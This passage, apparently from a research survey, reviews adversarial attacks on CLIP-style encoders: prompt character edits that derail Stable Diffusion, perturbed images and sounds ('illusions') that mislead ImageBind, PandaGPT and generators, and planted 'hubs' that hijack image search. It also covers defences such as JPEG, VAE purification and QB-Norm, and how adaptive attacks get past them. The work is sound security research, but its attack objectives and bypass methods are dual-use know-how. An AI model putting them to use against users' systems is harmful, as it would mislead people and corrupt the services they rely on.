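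The competing attack keeps the same objective and edits the prompt more heavily. A genetic algorithm replaces three characters anywhere in the prompt, and a tree search then chooses three more to append. Together they lowered CLIPScore to 0.149 on short prompts and 0.253 on long ones. Nearly all of this came from the replacements:

| Edits | CLIPScore, short prompts | CLIPScore, long prompts |
|---|---|---|
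| None | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Three characters appended | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| Three characters replaced | 0.163 | 0.256 |
| Both | 0.149 | 0.253 |

Damaging the words of a prompt is much more effective than adding to them, but it is also less impressive. Replacing three letters is enough to erase the word "cat", and no other word in "A photo of cat" identifies the subject. A person could not draw the right animal from such a prompt either. Xia, Dai and colleagues attribute the failures to the fragility of CLIP's text encoder, but on the short prompts some may be due to lost information.

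### One to four edits on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL

Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed only one to four edits, anywhere in the caption, and applied their rule against new English words. For this test they replaced the fast method described earlier with a slower, more thorough search. For each edit, the search first tries a test character at each of the 2L + 1 possible positions in a caption of L characters. It then tries the whole alphabet at the 20 most damaging positions.

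Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, so the objective is the same as in the pilot study. For SDXL, which has two, the search lowers the average of both similarities:

$$\min_{x'\in N(x)}\;\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(\tau_1(x),\tau_1(x')\big)+\cos\big(\tau_2(x),\tau_2(x')\big)\Big]$$

The researchers took captions from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions, and scored the generated pictures with a smaller CLIP model that neither generator uses. The table gives their results for the unmodified generators. The paper also tests hardened encoders, which a later section covers. CLIPScore here is the cosine multiplied by 100.

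| Edits | Stable Diffusion 1.5: similarity of the two prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5: CLIPScore | SDXL: similarity of the two prompts | SDXL: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31.5 | 1 | 31.9 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 27.5 | 0.68 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.48 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 19.5 | 0.34 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 17.4 | 0.26 | 19.1 |

Two edits lowered the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 27%, and the similarity between the generated picture and the photograph that the caption describes fell from 73.3 to 57.2. The best five-character string in the pilot study also lowered the score by 27%, but the prompts and the judging model were different.

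With two edits, the standard deviation of CLIPScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 doubled from 2.9 to 5.8, which suggests that some pictures still matched their captions while others failed completely. After two edits, SDXL drew entirely different pictures for two of the first five MS-COCO captions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a footballer for a caption about a grizzly bear, and a lizard for "A woma6n posing for the camera standing on >kis". The generator's safety filter flagged 2.2% of pictures instead of 0.6%, although the attack was not designed to trigger it.

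SDXL's second encoder gave little protection. After two edits, SDXL's CLIPScore had fallen by 7.3 points and Stable Diffusion 1.5's by 8.5. On captions from Flickr30k, another photograph dataset, both generators lost about 5.6 points. In both tests, the embeddings from SDXL's two encoders moved less than those from Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder, so the same embedding similarity can correspond to different amounts of damage in different generators. The two generators also differ in size and training, so no difference between them can be credited to the second encoder alone.

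The experiment also does not show whether an intact encoder can make up for a misled one, because the attack always targeted both of SDXL's encoders. Testing this would require edits prepared against only one of them.

### Edits that change the request

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether they needed the rule against new English words by attacking Stable Diffusion 1.5 without it. They fitted the generator with their hardened encoder and used two edits. "Grizzly bear" became "grizzly beer", a stop sign became a "shop sign", and a bunch of bananas became "a bunch of bandanas". The pictures matched the new captions, but they counted as damage because CLIPScore compares them with the old ones.

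Chanakya, Harsha and Singh introduced the rule in 2024. Abad Rocamora and colleagues' program enforces it by accepting an edit only if the altered prompt contains fewer dictionary words than before, so each edit has to break a word or merge two.

Some edits that change a prompt's meaning still pass the checks. The dictionary lacks some abbreviations and uncommon words, so the search could turn "grass" into "grads" and "a surf board" into "a smurf board". Counting words would also miss a change from "a green house" to "a greenhouse", which has two words instead of three but means a different building. The paper illustrates these problems with five captions but does not estimate how often they occur, so it is unclear how much of the fall in CLIPScore they explain. A researcher could find out by having people read a sample of the altered prompts and write down what each one describes.

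Abad Rocamora and colleagues review other studies of attacks on text, which use different rules. Some allow a letter to be replaced only by its neighbours on the keyboard, which imitates typing errors. Others forbid changes to short words and to the first and last letter of every word, or forbid special characters and second edits to the same word. Stricter rules keep the prompt readable but leave the attacker fewer possible edits. The researchers chose to change characters because changing whole words is more likely to alter the meaning. They cite a finding that 56.5% of one set of word-level attacks did so.

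Even a valid edit may not resemble anything a user would type. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) argues that the symbols and digits inserted by such attacks are not typical of real queries, and studies ordinary misspellings and rephrasings instead. This objection matters for estimating how often a generator will fail in daily use, but it matters less if a malicious plugin edits the prompt, since the plugin can insert any text and the user may never see the edited prompt.

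### Generators with T5, language models or several encoders

All the results so far come from generators that use only CLIP text encoders. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment on FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or a generator that uses a language model as its encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026), a study of backdoors, counts two text encoders in FLUX, three in Stable Diffusion 3 and four in HiDream-I1. It describes the security implications of using multiple encoders as "largely unexplored".

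According to *PROMPTMINER* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has the same two kinds of CLIP encoder as SDXL, plus T5-XXL. Researchers could easily give it the altered captions that Abad Rocamora and colleagues prepared for SDXL, and any difference in damage between the two models would be a first indication of how much T5 helps. FLUX.1 dev combines T5-XXL with a CLIP encoder of the type that Zhuang and colleagues attacked.

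T5 could plausibly compensate for an attack on CLIP. The altered prompt changes T5's output too, but the edits were selected for their effect on CLIP. For T5 they are closer to random noise, and random characters barely affected Stable Diffusion 1.4. In FLUX.1, where T5 supplies the vectors for the individual tokens, the picture might then stay close to the original request. To counter this, an attacker can add T5 to the search objective, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did with SDXL's second encoder. T5 is not trained to produce a single embedding for the whole prompt, so the attacker would need another measure of distance, such as the average shift of its token vectors. The same applies to language models like Gemma-2-2B, which encodes prompts in Lumina-Image 2.0 according to *oboro* (2025). How well such a search would work is unknown.

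*Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding–Level Augmentation* (Martirosyan and Karmanov, 2025) shows that a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3, produced very different pictures for "An image of dog in black" and "An image of dg in blak". Stable Diffusion 3 includes T5, so the example shows that T5 does not neutralise every misspelling. However, it is a single pair of pictures, and the researchers dropped the letters by hand. Their systematic tests either disturbed the vectors after the text encoders, which bypasses the encoders, or compared two fine-tuned versions of the generator on altered prompts.

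*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports that noise in the prompt lowered the CLIPScore of FLUX 1.1 Pro only from 32.05 to 32.00. This is weak evidence about how the model would respond to an attack, because random characters in the pilot study also did almost nothing to a generator that a directed search could mislead. *MetaLogic* (2025) departs further from the original design and gives FLUX.1 dev and DALL-E 3 pairs of prompts that are worded differently but logically equivalent. DALL-E 3 normally expands a prompt before drawing it, so the experimenters had to add an instruction asking it not to. Without that instruction, DALL-E 3 would rewrite an attacker's edited prompt before drawing it.

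The closest thing to a direct test is a study by Li and colleagues of four text-to-video generators, ModelScope, CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. They report that attacks made for image generators, including the query-free attack of Zhuang and colleagues, caused "only marginal degradation" when adapted to video. According to them, how far a prompt moves in the encoder's space does not predict what happens to the video.

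The video generators were still vulnerable to small changes. Li and colleagues built an end-to-end attack, which generates a video for each candidate prompt and keeps the change that most reduces the match between the video and the original text. Within a few dozen queries, the attack degraded the videos substantially by replacing one word with a synonym or inserting one word. Whole-word edits can change what the prompt asks for, though the researchers required the new prompt to remain similar in meaning. Text-to-video models may use CLIP, T5 or a multimodal language model as their encoder, and they also differ from image generators in everything after the encoder. The weak result of the encoder-only attack could therefore come from the encoder or from the later components, and only a test on image generators with the newer encoders would separate the two explanations.

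## Experiments that pass one altered input to several tasks

An attacker who alters an image may not know which system will receive it, whereas one who alters a prompt usually targets a generator. Researchers test whether one perturbation can mislead several systems that share an encoder by creating it using only the encoder, then passing the altered image to several tasks.

Zhang and colleagues passed each altered image or sound to several tasks. They call the altered file an adversarial illusion because it looks or sounds like the original to a person, but its embedding is close to that of a text the attacker chose.

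### Making an illusion

The experiments use two encoders that extend CLIP to sound. ImageBind places sounds and thermal images in the embedding space of an existing CLIP model, and AudioCLIP fine-tunes a different CLIP model on audiovisual data. The attacker minimises $L=1-\cos(\theta(x+\delta),\theta(y))$, which involves the encoder but not the later task. The search method, projected gradient descent, shifts every value by a small step λ in the direction that lowers L, then cuts any change larger than the budget ε down to ε:

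$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\text{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta-\lambda\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues repeated this step 7,500 times per file. For sounds, they changed the values of the recording's spectrogram (for ImageBind) or waveform (for AudioCLIP) instead of colours.

### White-box results in four kinds of task

For the classification test, the researchers gave each of 100 ImageNet photographs a randomly chosen target label, written as "A photo of a" plus the label. The success rates below are the share of images that the classifier assigned to their target labels or, for genuine pairs, the share it labelled correctly.

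| Input | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: success | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine image-text pair | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered image, target text | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Budget 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Budget 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Budget 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 made an image about twice as similar to the wrong text as an unaltered image is to its own text.

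Attacks on sounds gave comparable results with slightly larger changes. With a budget of 0.01, ImageBind assigned 67% of altered recordings to the target label, and searches using the recordings returned the target caption first in 48% of cases. With a budget of 0.05, the figures were 100% and 99%. At the smaller budget, the attack succeeded less often in search than in classification, even though similarity to the target was higher (0.33 compared with 0.28). The search test used full captions instead of short labels, and some captions may have described similar sounds and scored close to the target.

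The next test used BindDiffusion, which generates a picture from an ImageBind embedding. The researchers gave it the embeddings of illusions made with a budget of 16/255 and had a separate classifier label the pictures. The target was the classifier's first choice for 64% of the pictures and among its first five for 92%. With embeddings of clean photographs, the correct object was the first choice for only 42% and among the first five for 64%. One possible reason the attacker's targets were easier to recognise is that the target text names a single object, whereas a photograph's embedding also reflects its background and composition. The paper states that the researchers kept only photographs for which the generator produced correctly classified pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the 42%.

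The same separate classifier, which is outside the CLIP family, still gave 77% of the illusions their original label when applied to them directly. It gave none of them the target label.

To test text generation, Zhang and colleagues used PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind embeddings. They altered thermal images of street scenes to move their embeddings closer to that of the text "A criminal with a gun". They then asked PandaGPT what was in each image and had GPT-4o judge whether the answer described anything unsafe. GPT-4o judged none of the answers about the original images unsafe. For the altered images, the share judged unsafe is 64% in the paper's prose and 68% in its table. This criterion is looser than the one in the picture test, because an answer could count as unsafe without mentioning a criminal or a gun.

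The 2026 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* still cites illusions as an example of what can go wrong in a shared embedding space. But the two generative systems date from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues say the systems' output is often poor. Both systems also receive a single embedding per image, so the results may not carry over to chatbots that receive one vector per image patch.

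### How similar is similar enough

The generator needed a much higher similarity than the classifier. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that could only query ImageBind, and stopped it once the similarity was high enough to fool the classifier. The similarity then averaged 0.26, and the attack succeeded against the classifier on 98% of images. When BindDiffusion generated pictures from the same embeddings, the classifier that labelled them never ranked the target first, and ranked it in the top five in only 3% of cases. Letting the search continue raised the average similarity to 0.37, and the target then ranked first in 38% of cases and in the top five in 58%.

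A similarity of 0.26 is slightly below that of a genuine pair. It is enough to fool a classifier because the target only has to score higher than the other labels, as in the margin criterion, and this version of the attack also pushed the embedding away from those labels. A lower similarity can be enough when there are fewer labels. In a test on thermal images with only two labels, "Person" and "Street", ImageBind mislabelled 87% of images at a similarity of 0.17, although it had mislabelled 32% before the attack. A generator doesn't choose from a list, so the embedding has to resemble the target closely enough to determine what the picture shows.

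*Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025) measured this threshold for the same generator. The white-box attack ran until a classifier recognised the target in the generated picture. The similarity at that point averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Some of these first successes may have been due to chance, so an attacker who wants reliable results probably needs a higher similarity.

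The threshold also depends on the target and on how the attacker approaches it. In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeated the illusions attack on ImageBind and BindDiffusion with "A huge tiger" as the only target text. At a similarity of 0.55, 19% of the generated pictures showed a tiger. Zhang and colleagues reported twice that success rate at a similarity of 0.37.

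### Aiming at a picture instead of a text

Dou and colleagues blame the gap between image and text embeddings. A photograph of a tiger had a similarity of only 0.29 with the words "A huge tiger", but 0.67 with a picture Stable Diffusion generated from those words. An image embedding that nearly matches a text embedding is therefore unlike that of any ordinary photograph, and a generator may handle it badly.

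The CrossFire attack first uses Stable Diffusion to generate an image from the target text, then perturbs the victim's photograph until its embedding is close to that of the generated image. It minimises the squared distance between the two normalised embeddings. This squared distance equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so the objective is essentially the same as in the illusions attack, but with a different target.

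The researchers passed the same altered photographs to the released versions of BindDiffusion and PandaGPT. For 100 ImageNet photographs, the table shows the share of generated pictures that a classifier labelled as a tiger and the share of generated texts that contained the word "tiger".

| Budget | Illusions: pictures | Illusions: texts | CrossFire: pictures | CrossFire: texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
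| 1/255 | 19% | 12% | 23% | 19% |
| 4/255 | 48% | 36% | 76% | 72% |
| 16/255 | 51% | 47% | 98% | 87% |

At the largest of these budgets, the similarity to the target was 0.93 for illusions and 0.97 for CrossFire. These numbers are not comparable, because the first measures closeness to a text and the second closeness to a picture. Before any perturbation, they were 0.03 and 0.42. They therefore don't support Dou and colleagues' conclusion that CrossFire works better even at comparable similarity. The success rates do support a narrower conclusion, that an attacker can get very close to the target text without making the generator draw what it describes.

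The test was fairly easy for the attacker. The classifier had only ten possible labels, all animals, and every image attack in the table had the same target. The attack also conveyed the main subject much more reliably than the details. When the researchers changed the target to "A dog is playing ball", CrossFire reached almost the same similarity (0.96) at 16/255, but only 56% of the pictures showed both the dog and the ball, and only 14% of the texts mentioned both.

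### One patch for every image

An attacker who only wants the system to fail can use the same perturbation on every image. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this with a visible patch in the bottom right corner that covers about 3% of the picture. A small neural network generates the patch. It is trained to push the embedding of each patched image away from those of the original image and its caption, and to change which images are neighbours in the embedding space.

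Zhou and colleagues designed the attack to work against models whose developers leave CLIP unchanged and train a new final layer on their own data. This training moves the boundaries between classes, so an image pushed just past the old boundary could end up on the correct side of the new one. The patch is meant to push images much farther past the old boundary.

They tested the attack on eight classification datasets and four retrieval datasets. They measured its success by the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for classification, and for retrieval by the drop in mean average precision, which measures how high the relevant items rank. A patch prepared on NUS-WIDE, a collection of labelled photographs, lowered classification accuracy by 72 points on ImageNet and by 43 on images from Wikipedia, averaged over five versions of CLIP. In retrieval, mean average precision fell by 59 to 72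 points for the ViT-B/16 version and by 20 to 48 points for the ResNet101 version.

The loss of precision also depended on the direction of the search. With ResNet101 on NUS-WIDE, precision fell by 36 points when patched images were used to search for texts, but by only 4 when texts were used to search for patched images. If every image in the collection carried the same patch, their embeddings may all have shifted in a similar direction, which would leave much of their ranking unchanged. Patching only some of the images might give a different result.

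Zhou and colleagues then trained the new layers on perturbed images as a defence, but this helped little. With ViT-B/16 on the Pascal-Sentence dataset, the loss for image queries even rose, from 66 points to 77. This fits the finding of Xing and colleagues that training the last layer on perturbed images cannot make up for a vulnerable encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) continues this line of work and examines what CLIP's weakness to universal perturbations means for large vision-language models.

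### Models that changed the encoder

The tasks so far used the encoder as released, apart from a new last layer in the AdvCLIP experiments. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied models whose developers had fine-tuned CLIP for a new purpose, such as DenseCLIP, an object detector that finds and names each object in a picture, and ZegCLIP, which assigns every pixel to a category.

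The researchers used CLIP, DenseCLIP or both to prepare perturbations with a budget of 8/255, and passed each altered image to both models. They measured retrieval by Recall@1, the share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first. They measured detection by mean average precision, which here depends on whether the detector locates and names objects correctly.

| Perturbation prepared on | Detection with DenseCLIP (precision, %) | Retrieval with CLIP (Recall@1, %) |
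|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 24.0 | 46.24 |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.08 |
| Both at the same time | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| DenseCLIP first, then CLIP | 5.1 | 0.24 |

An attack that almost eliminated correct retrieval barely affected detection, and an attack on the detector likewise barely affected retrieval. Optimising against both models at once did not help, because their gradients often pointed in different directions and the detector's gradients dominated. Liu and colleagues therefore split the perturbation budget, using 6/255 to attack the detector and then 2/255 to attack CLIP. When they used the same split but attacked CLIP first, the detector attack mostly undid the CLIP attack, and retrieval lost only 14.5% of its original accuracy.

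The two-stage attack damaged both systems, but it needs the gradients of the fine-tuned model. An attacker who has only the public encoder would be limited to the results in the row labelled "CLIP". The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports the relative loss in detection for the same setting as 78.8% in one table and 89.8% in another.

The experiment does not show why the attack on CLIP failed against the detector. One possible reason is that fine-tuning had changed CLIP's weights. Another is that a detector needs information about each location in the image, while retrieval uses one embedding for the whole image. Training a detector on top of a frozen CLIP would separate these explanations. If the attack still failed, the difference in how the two tasks use CLIP's output would be enough to explain the failure.

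### Cleaning the input

A developer can try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of a typical perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their illusions, the classifier assigned 5% of them to the target with ImageBind and 27% with AudioCLIP, down from 100%.

They then designed an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding provides no useful gradient, so they replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search. The new illusions fooled the classifier in 88% and 94% of cases after compression, and in 72% and 98% without it.

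Making the illusions robust to compression reduced their similarity to the target. With ImageBind, the similarity after compression was 0.40, compared with 0.77 for an uncompressed ordinary illusion made in the same number of steps. A similarity of 0.40 was enough for the attack to succeed on the classifier, but at 0.37 the generator drew the target in only 38% of cases. Zhang and colleagues tested the adaptive attack only on classification, so compression might still protect the generator.

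CrossFire withstood compression without being adapted to it. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, 91% of the generated pictures and 79% of the texts still contained the tiger after compression, and resizing or rotating the image made almost no difference. But Akbarian and colleagues found that JPEG compression removed the target entirely from pictures generated from ordinary illusions. The studies used different targets, label lists and possibly compression strengths, and none of them compared the two attacks under the same compression.

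Another defence tries to detect suspicious images instead of cleaning them. It relies on the expectation that a slight blur or rotation barely changes the embedding of a normal image. With ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.88 between normal images and their altered copies, but only 0.37 for illusions. Illusions built to survive JPEG reached 0.78. They consider the defence defeated because the similarities for these illusions overlap with those for normal images. But a gap remains between the averages, and averages do not measure how many illusions a detector would still catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms.

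### The consensus defence and adaptive attacks

Akbarian and colleagues proposed a more elaborate way to clean the image. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, produces ten slightly different reconstructions of the input. The pipeline processes each one separately and keeps the most common result. In the picture test, BindDiffusion generates a picture from each reconstruction, a classifier labels the pictures, and the most common label is chosen.

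The researchers tested the defence on the published illusions, which were not designed to evade it. The table gives the classifier's label for the generated picture.

| Defence | Target label, attacked input | Original label, attacked input | Original label, clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Small random distortion (affine) | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| One VAE reconstruction | 0% | 22% | 43% |
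| Ten VAE reconstructions with a vote | 0% | 43% | 46% |

The target appeared among the first five labels 2% of the time, down from 90%. But every defence in the table removed the target as first choice, including JPEG, which an adaptive attack had already defeated in classification. The ten reconstructions were better at recovering the original subject. Part of that advantage may come from the vote, which also helped on clean inputs, and the paper reports no test of JPEG or random distortion with a vote. Additional reconstructions made little difference when the output was text.

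The researchers put the extra running time at less than 2%, but this figure covers only the VAE. The vote also requires running everything after the VAE ten times, and it works only for results that can match, such as labels. In image generation, the user would still have to choose one of ten pictures.

The paper includes an adaptive test, although its related-work section describes the setting as black-box. An attacker with access to the VAE computed gradients through it for up to 3,000 steps. No attack reached the success threshold, a similarity of 0.8, and most stayed below 0.19. The threshold is strict, since successful attacks on the undefended generator averaged 0.52, but values below 0.19 would also fall well short of a looser threshold.

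A more serious doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. Akbarian and colleagues write that the VAE disrupts the flow of gradients, so the attack may have failed only because it followed poor ones. The VAE also draws random numbers, and a perturbation tuned to one draw may not work on the next. As *Keep It Real* (2025) explains, attackers commonly deal with random defences by averaging gradients over many passes. Applied to this defence, the objective would be

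$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[1-\cos\big(\theta(G(x+\delta,\omega_k)),\,\theta(y)\big)\Big]$$

where G is the VAE and ω₁ to ω_K are separate random draws. Akbarian and colleagues report no such averaging. For comparison, *ATAC* (2025), which proposes a different defence for CLIP, describes two attacks with full knowledge of every component of that defence, and at least one of them averages in this way.

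In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared averaged attacks on one image-cleaning method and tested them on others. With perturbations limited to only 4/255, the classifier behind the defence was wrong in 80.4% of cases, averaged over filters, compression and diffusion models that clean images. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), an adaptive attack on images of web-shop pages lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression as the defence, and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

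Neither study tested the consensus defence. Wang and colleagues also counted any wrong answer as a success in their 80.4% figure, whereas an illusion must produce the answer the attacker chose, which is much harder. At 4/255, most of the attacks they compared almost never produced a chosen label on a model other than the one used to prepare them.

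## Experiments on image search

A searchable collection grows whenever someone uploads an item, unlike a classifier's fixed list of labels. Each new item is a possible result for every query, so one altered image can affect thousands of searches. The attacker doesn't have to know what else the collection contains, but the image's embedding must be close to those of many unrelated queries. Researchers call such an item a hub, and some images become hubs without any attack.

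### Natural hubs

Suppose the queries "a bowl of soup", "a red bicycle" and "a sleeping dog" have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 0, 1, …), with zeros in all remaining positions. The correct images have similarities of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50 with their respective queries. A fourth image has the embedding (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, …), so its similarity with each query is 0.58. It ranks first for the bicycle and dog queries, although it shows neither a bicycle nor a dog.

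In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated embeddings are all about equally far apart, so an item slightly nearer the centre has an advantage in almost every search. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* how a few items turn up in results far more often than average, while others, called anti-hubs, hardly ever appear.

*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the illusions study, measured the effect on 5,000 MS-COCO images, using their 25,000 captions as queries. On average, an image is the top result for five queries. With ImageBind as the encoder, the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102.

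### Adversarial hubs

To make a hub on purpose, the attacker starts with any image, such as an advertisement, and collects 100 captions of the kind that users might type. Averaging the normalised embeddings $q_1,\dots,q_n$ of these captions gives their centre c. The attacker then perturbs the image x to maximise

$$\cos\big(\theta(x+\delta),\,c\big),\qquad c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i$$

The attack uses the same search method as for illusions, with 1,000 steps and a budget of 16/255. The resulting hub ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, about 200 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

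The centre c is a good target because it is typically closer to a caption than the right image is. The average similarity between c and the captions equals the length of c, and the square of that length is the average similarity over all pairs of captions. With ImageBind, two random captions have an average similarity of 0.219, so the centre's average similarity to the captions should be about 0.47, the square root of 0.219. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. An image and its own caption have an average similarity of only 0.311. The perturbed images did not quite reach the centre, but their average similarity to the captions was still higher than that, at 0.392.

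Aiming at the single most central caption instead of the average worked much less well, reaching first place for only 11.8% of queries. The table gives the main results for four encoders.

| Encoder | Hub ranked first | Right image first: before | Right image first: with hub | Right image in first ten: before | Right image in first ten: with hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 48.4% | 10.9% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
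| OpenCLIP, ViT | 84.4% | 48.5% | 11.3% | 81.1% | 79.9% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet50 | 97.6% | 28.3% | 1.4% | 64.1% | 62.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 18.8% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

The last two columns barely differ because one hub takes up only one place in the results. Someone who looks at ten results sees one irrelevant image and usually the right one too, but a program that uses only the first result mostly receives the attacker's image. Filling the whole first page would require several hubs, and the study inserted only one at a time.

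Searching for images with images was more robust. The researchers searched a collection of 200 bird photographs, one per species, using 5,724 other bird photographs as queries. With ImageBind, the hub ranked first for 5.5% of queries and among the first ten for 87.7%. They suggest that images lie closer to each other than to texts, so a hub similar enough to a text query to outrank the right image may not outrank it for an image query. The 87.7% figure is partly due to the small collection, since ten results are 5% of it.

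All these attackers had the encoder's weights. Hubs made using three other encoders ranked first for about 76% of queries when the search used OpenCLIP's ViT, and 77% when it used ImageBind, which contains that ViT's image encoder. When the search used either of the remaining two encoders, the figure was at most 0.2%. The researchers also attacked an image search application from Pinecone, a database company, without access to its encoder. The section on commercial services covers that test.

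The attack also depended on a good sample of the queries and lost most of its effect without one. When the attackers' 100 captions came from a different dataset, the share of MS-COCO queries for which the hub ranked first fell from 85.1% to 35.8% with captions of videos, 10.6% with captions of sounds and 4.8% with descriptions of birds.

### Hubs aimed at one concept

A seller of hiking boots may want to reach only searches about hiking. To make a hub for one topic, the attacker averages only the captions on that topic. Zhang and colleagues defined some topics by choosing 100 words and collecting the captions that contained each one, and others by having a program sort all the captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning.

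A hub made for a word ranked first for 28.6% of queries containing that word and 0.2% of other queries. A hub made for a cluster ranked first for every query in the cluster, but also for 8.6% of unrelated queries. That is more than 2,000 queries, about twenty times as many as for the strongest natural hub, so such a hub is conspicuous.

For the word hubs, the attacker averaged all the captions containing the word, and these captions were also the test queries. In another experiment, the attacker used captions from the video dataset instead of the test queries. Cluster hubs still ranked first for 91.1% of the MS-COCO queries in their cluster, so an attacker who targets a narrow topic depends less on knowing the exact queries.

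### Defences that rescale scores

Since a hub is similar to nearly everything, a search engine can give less weight to the scores of such items. Querybank normalisation (QB-Norm) keeps a bank of typical queries and records each item's similarity to them. If the top result for a new query had also come up for queries in the bank, the engine replaces the similarity $s_j$ of item j with

$$s'_j=\frac{e^{\beta s_j}}{\sum_b e^{\beta p_{jb}}}$$

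where $p_{jb}$ is the item's similarity to bank query b, and β sets the strength of the correction. Take β = 20 and ten bank queries. A hub with a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to all ten bank queries gets a score of 0.1. An ordinary image with a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and one bank query, and 0.01 to the other nine, gets 0.98 and moves ahead.

The correction depends on what is in the bank. If none of the ten queries concerns the topic of a concept hub, its denominator is as small as that of an ordinary image, and the hub keeps its lead. The results with ImageBind fit this explanation:

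| Hub made for | Tested on | First place without QB-Norm | First place with QB-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | All queries | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| One word | Queries with the word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| One cluster | Queries in the cluster | 100% | 95.3% |
| One cluster | Other queries | 8.6% | 0.1% |

QB-Norm stopped the universal hub from ranking first, but the hub still appeared in the top ten results for 12.2% of queries. QB-Norm mainly stopped cluster hubs from appearing under topics the attacker had not targeted, which makes the attack harder to notice.

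The defence also takes a lot of computation, because the engine has to recalculate the records whenever the collection changes. If it does so only periodically, the defence doesn't counter a new hub until the next update. With a variant that runs over 100 times faster, the universal hub appeared in the first ten results for 45.2% of queries. The bank must also resemble the actual queries. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), which proposes a newer rescaling method, reports considerably worse retrieval when the bank comes from another dataset.

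Developers can also try to reduce hubs during training. *NeighborRetr* (2025) does this while distinguishing good hubs from bad ones. An item may come up often because it is relevant to many queries. In the bird collection, for example, each photograph is the right answer to about 28 queries. Another idea is to shrink the gap between image and text embeddings, but *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) shows that a badly tuned correction can create new hubs. In the worst setting of one method, 33,804 correct classifications became wrong, and on average 67.2% of them went to five classes.

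None of the hubs in the QB-Norm tests was designed to evade rescaling, and Zhang and colleagues leave such adaptive attacks to future work. They did adapt hubs to a different defence, which compresses, blurs or distorts images before encoding them, and those hubs still ranked first for 24.6% of queries. An attacker may not need a new kind of hub to get around QB-Norm. The defence hardly affects concept hubs, so uploading one per topic could cover many topics, although nobody has tested how well this works.

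### Scanning the collection

An operator can look for hubs and remove them instead of correcting scores. The tool that Habler and colleagues built at Cisco runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears among the first 20 results. It compares each count with the median and checks whether the queries that return an item come from many unrelated topics. In a test on about 5,000 MS-COCO images with ten planted hubs, nine of the hubs were among the ten items the tool ranked most suspicious, and all ten were among the top 20.

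Concept hubs were harder to find. When the collection also contained 15 harmless items that came up for all kinds of queries, those items filled the first ten places on the list, ahead of all ten concept hubs. Scanning with queries on the hubs' topic found all ten. An operator would therefore have to repeat the scan for every topic an attacker might choose.

The researchers optimised the planted hubs directly as vectors, without finding images that produce them. Real perturbed images may stand out less. To measure false alarms, the researchers also scanned a million web passages without planted hubs. The 1,000 most suspicious passages all scored below 10, compared with 13 to 17 for the planted hubs, but the planted hubs' scores came from much smaller collections. Habler and colleagues have not yet tested the tool against attackers who know how it works.

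### A single text that matches most images

Hubs can also be texts. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) looked for one text that is similar to as many images as possible. They first computed the mean of the normalised embeddings of the images in the MS-COCO validation set. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a vector pointing in the direction of this mean has the highest possible average similarity to those images.

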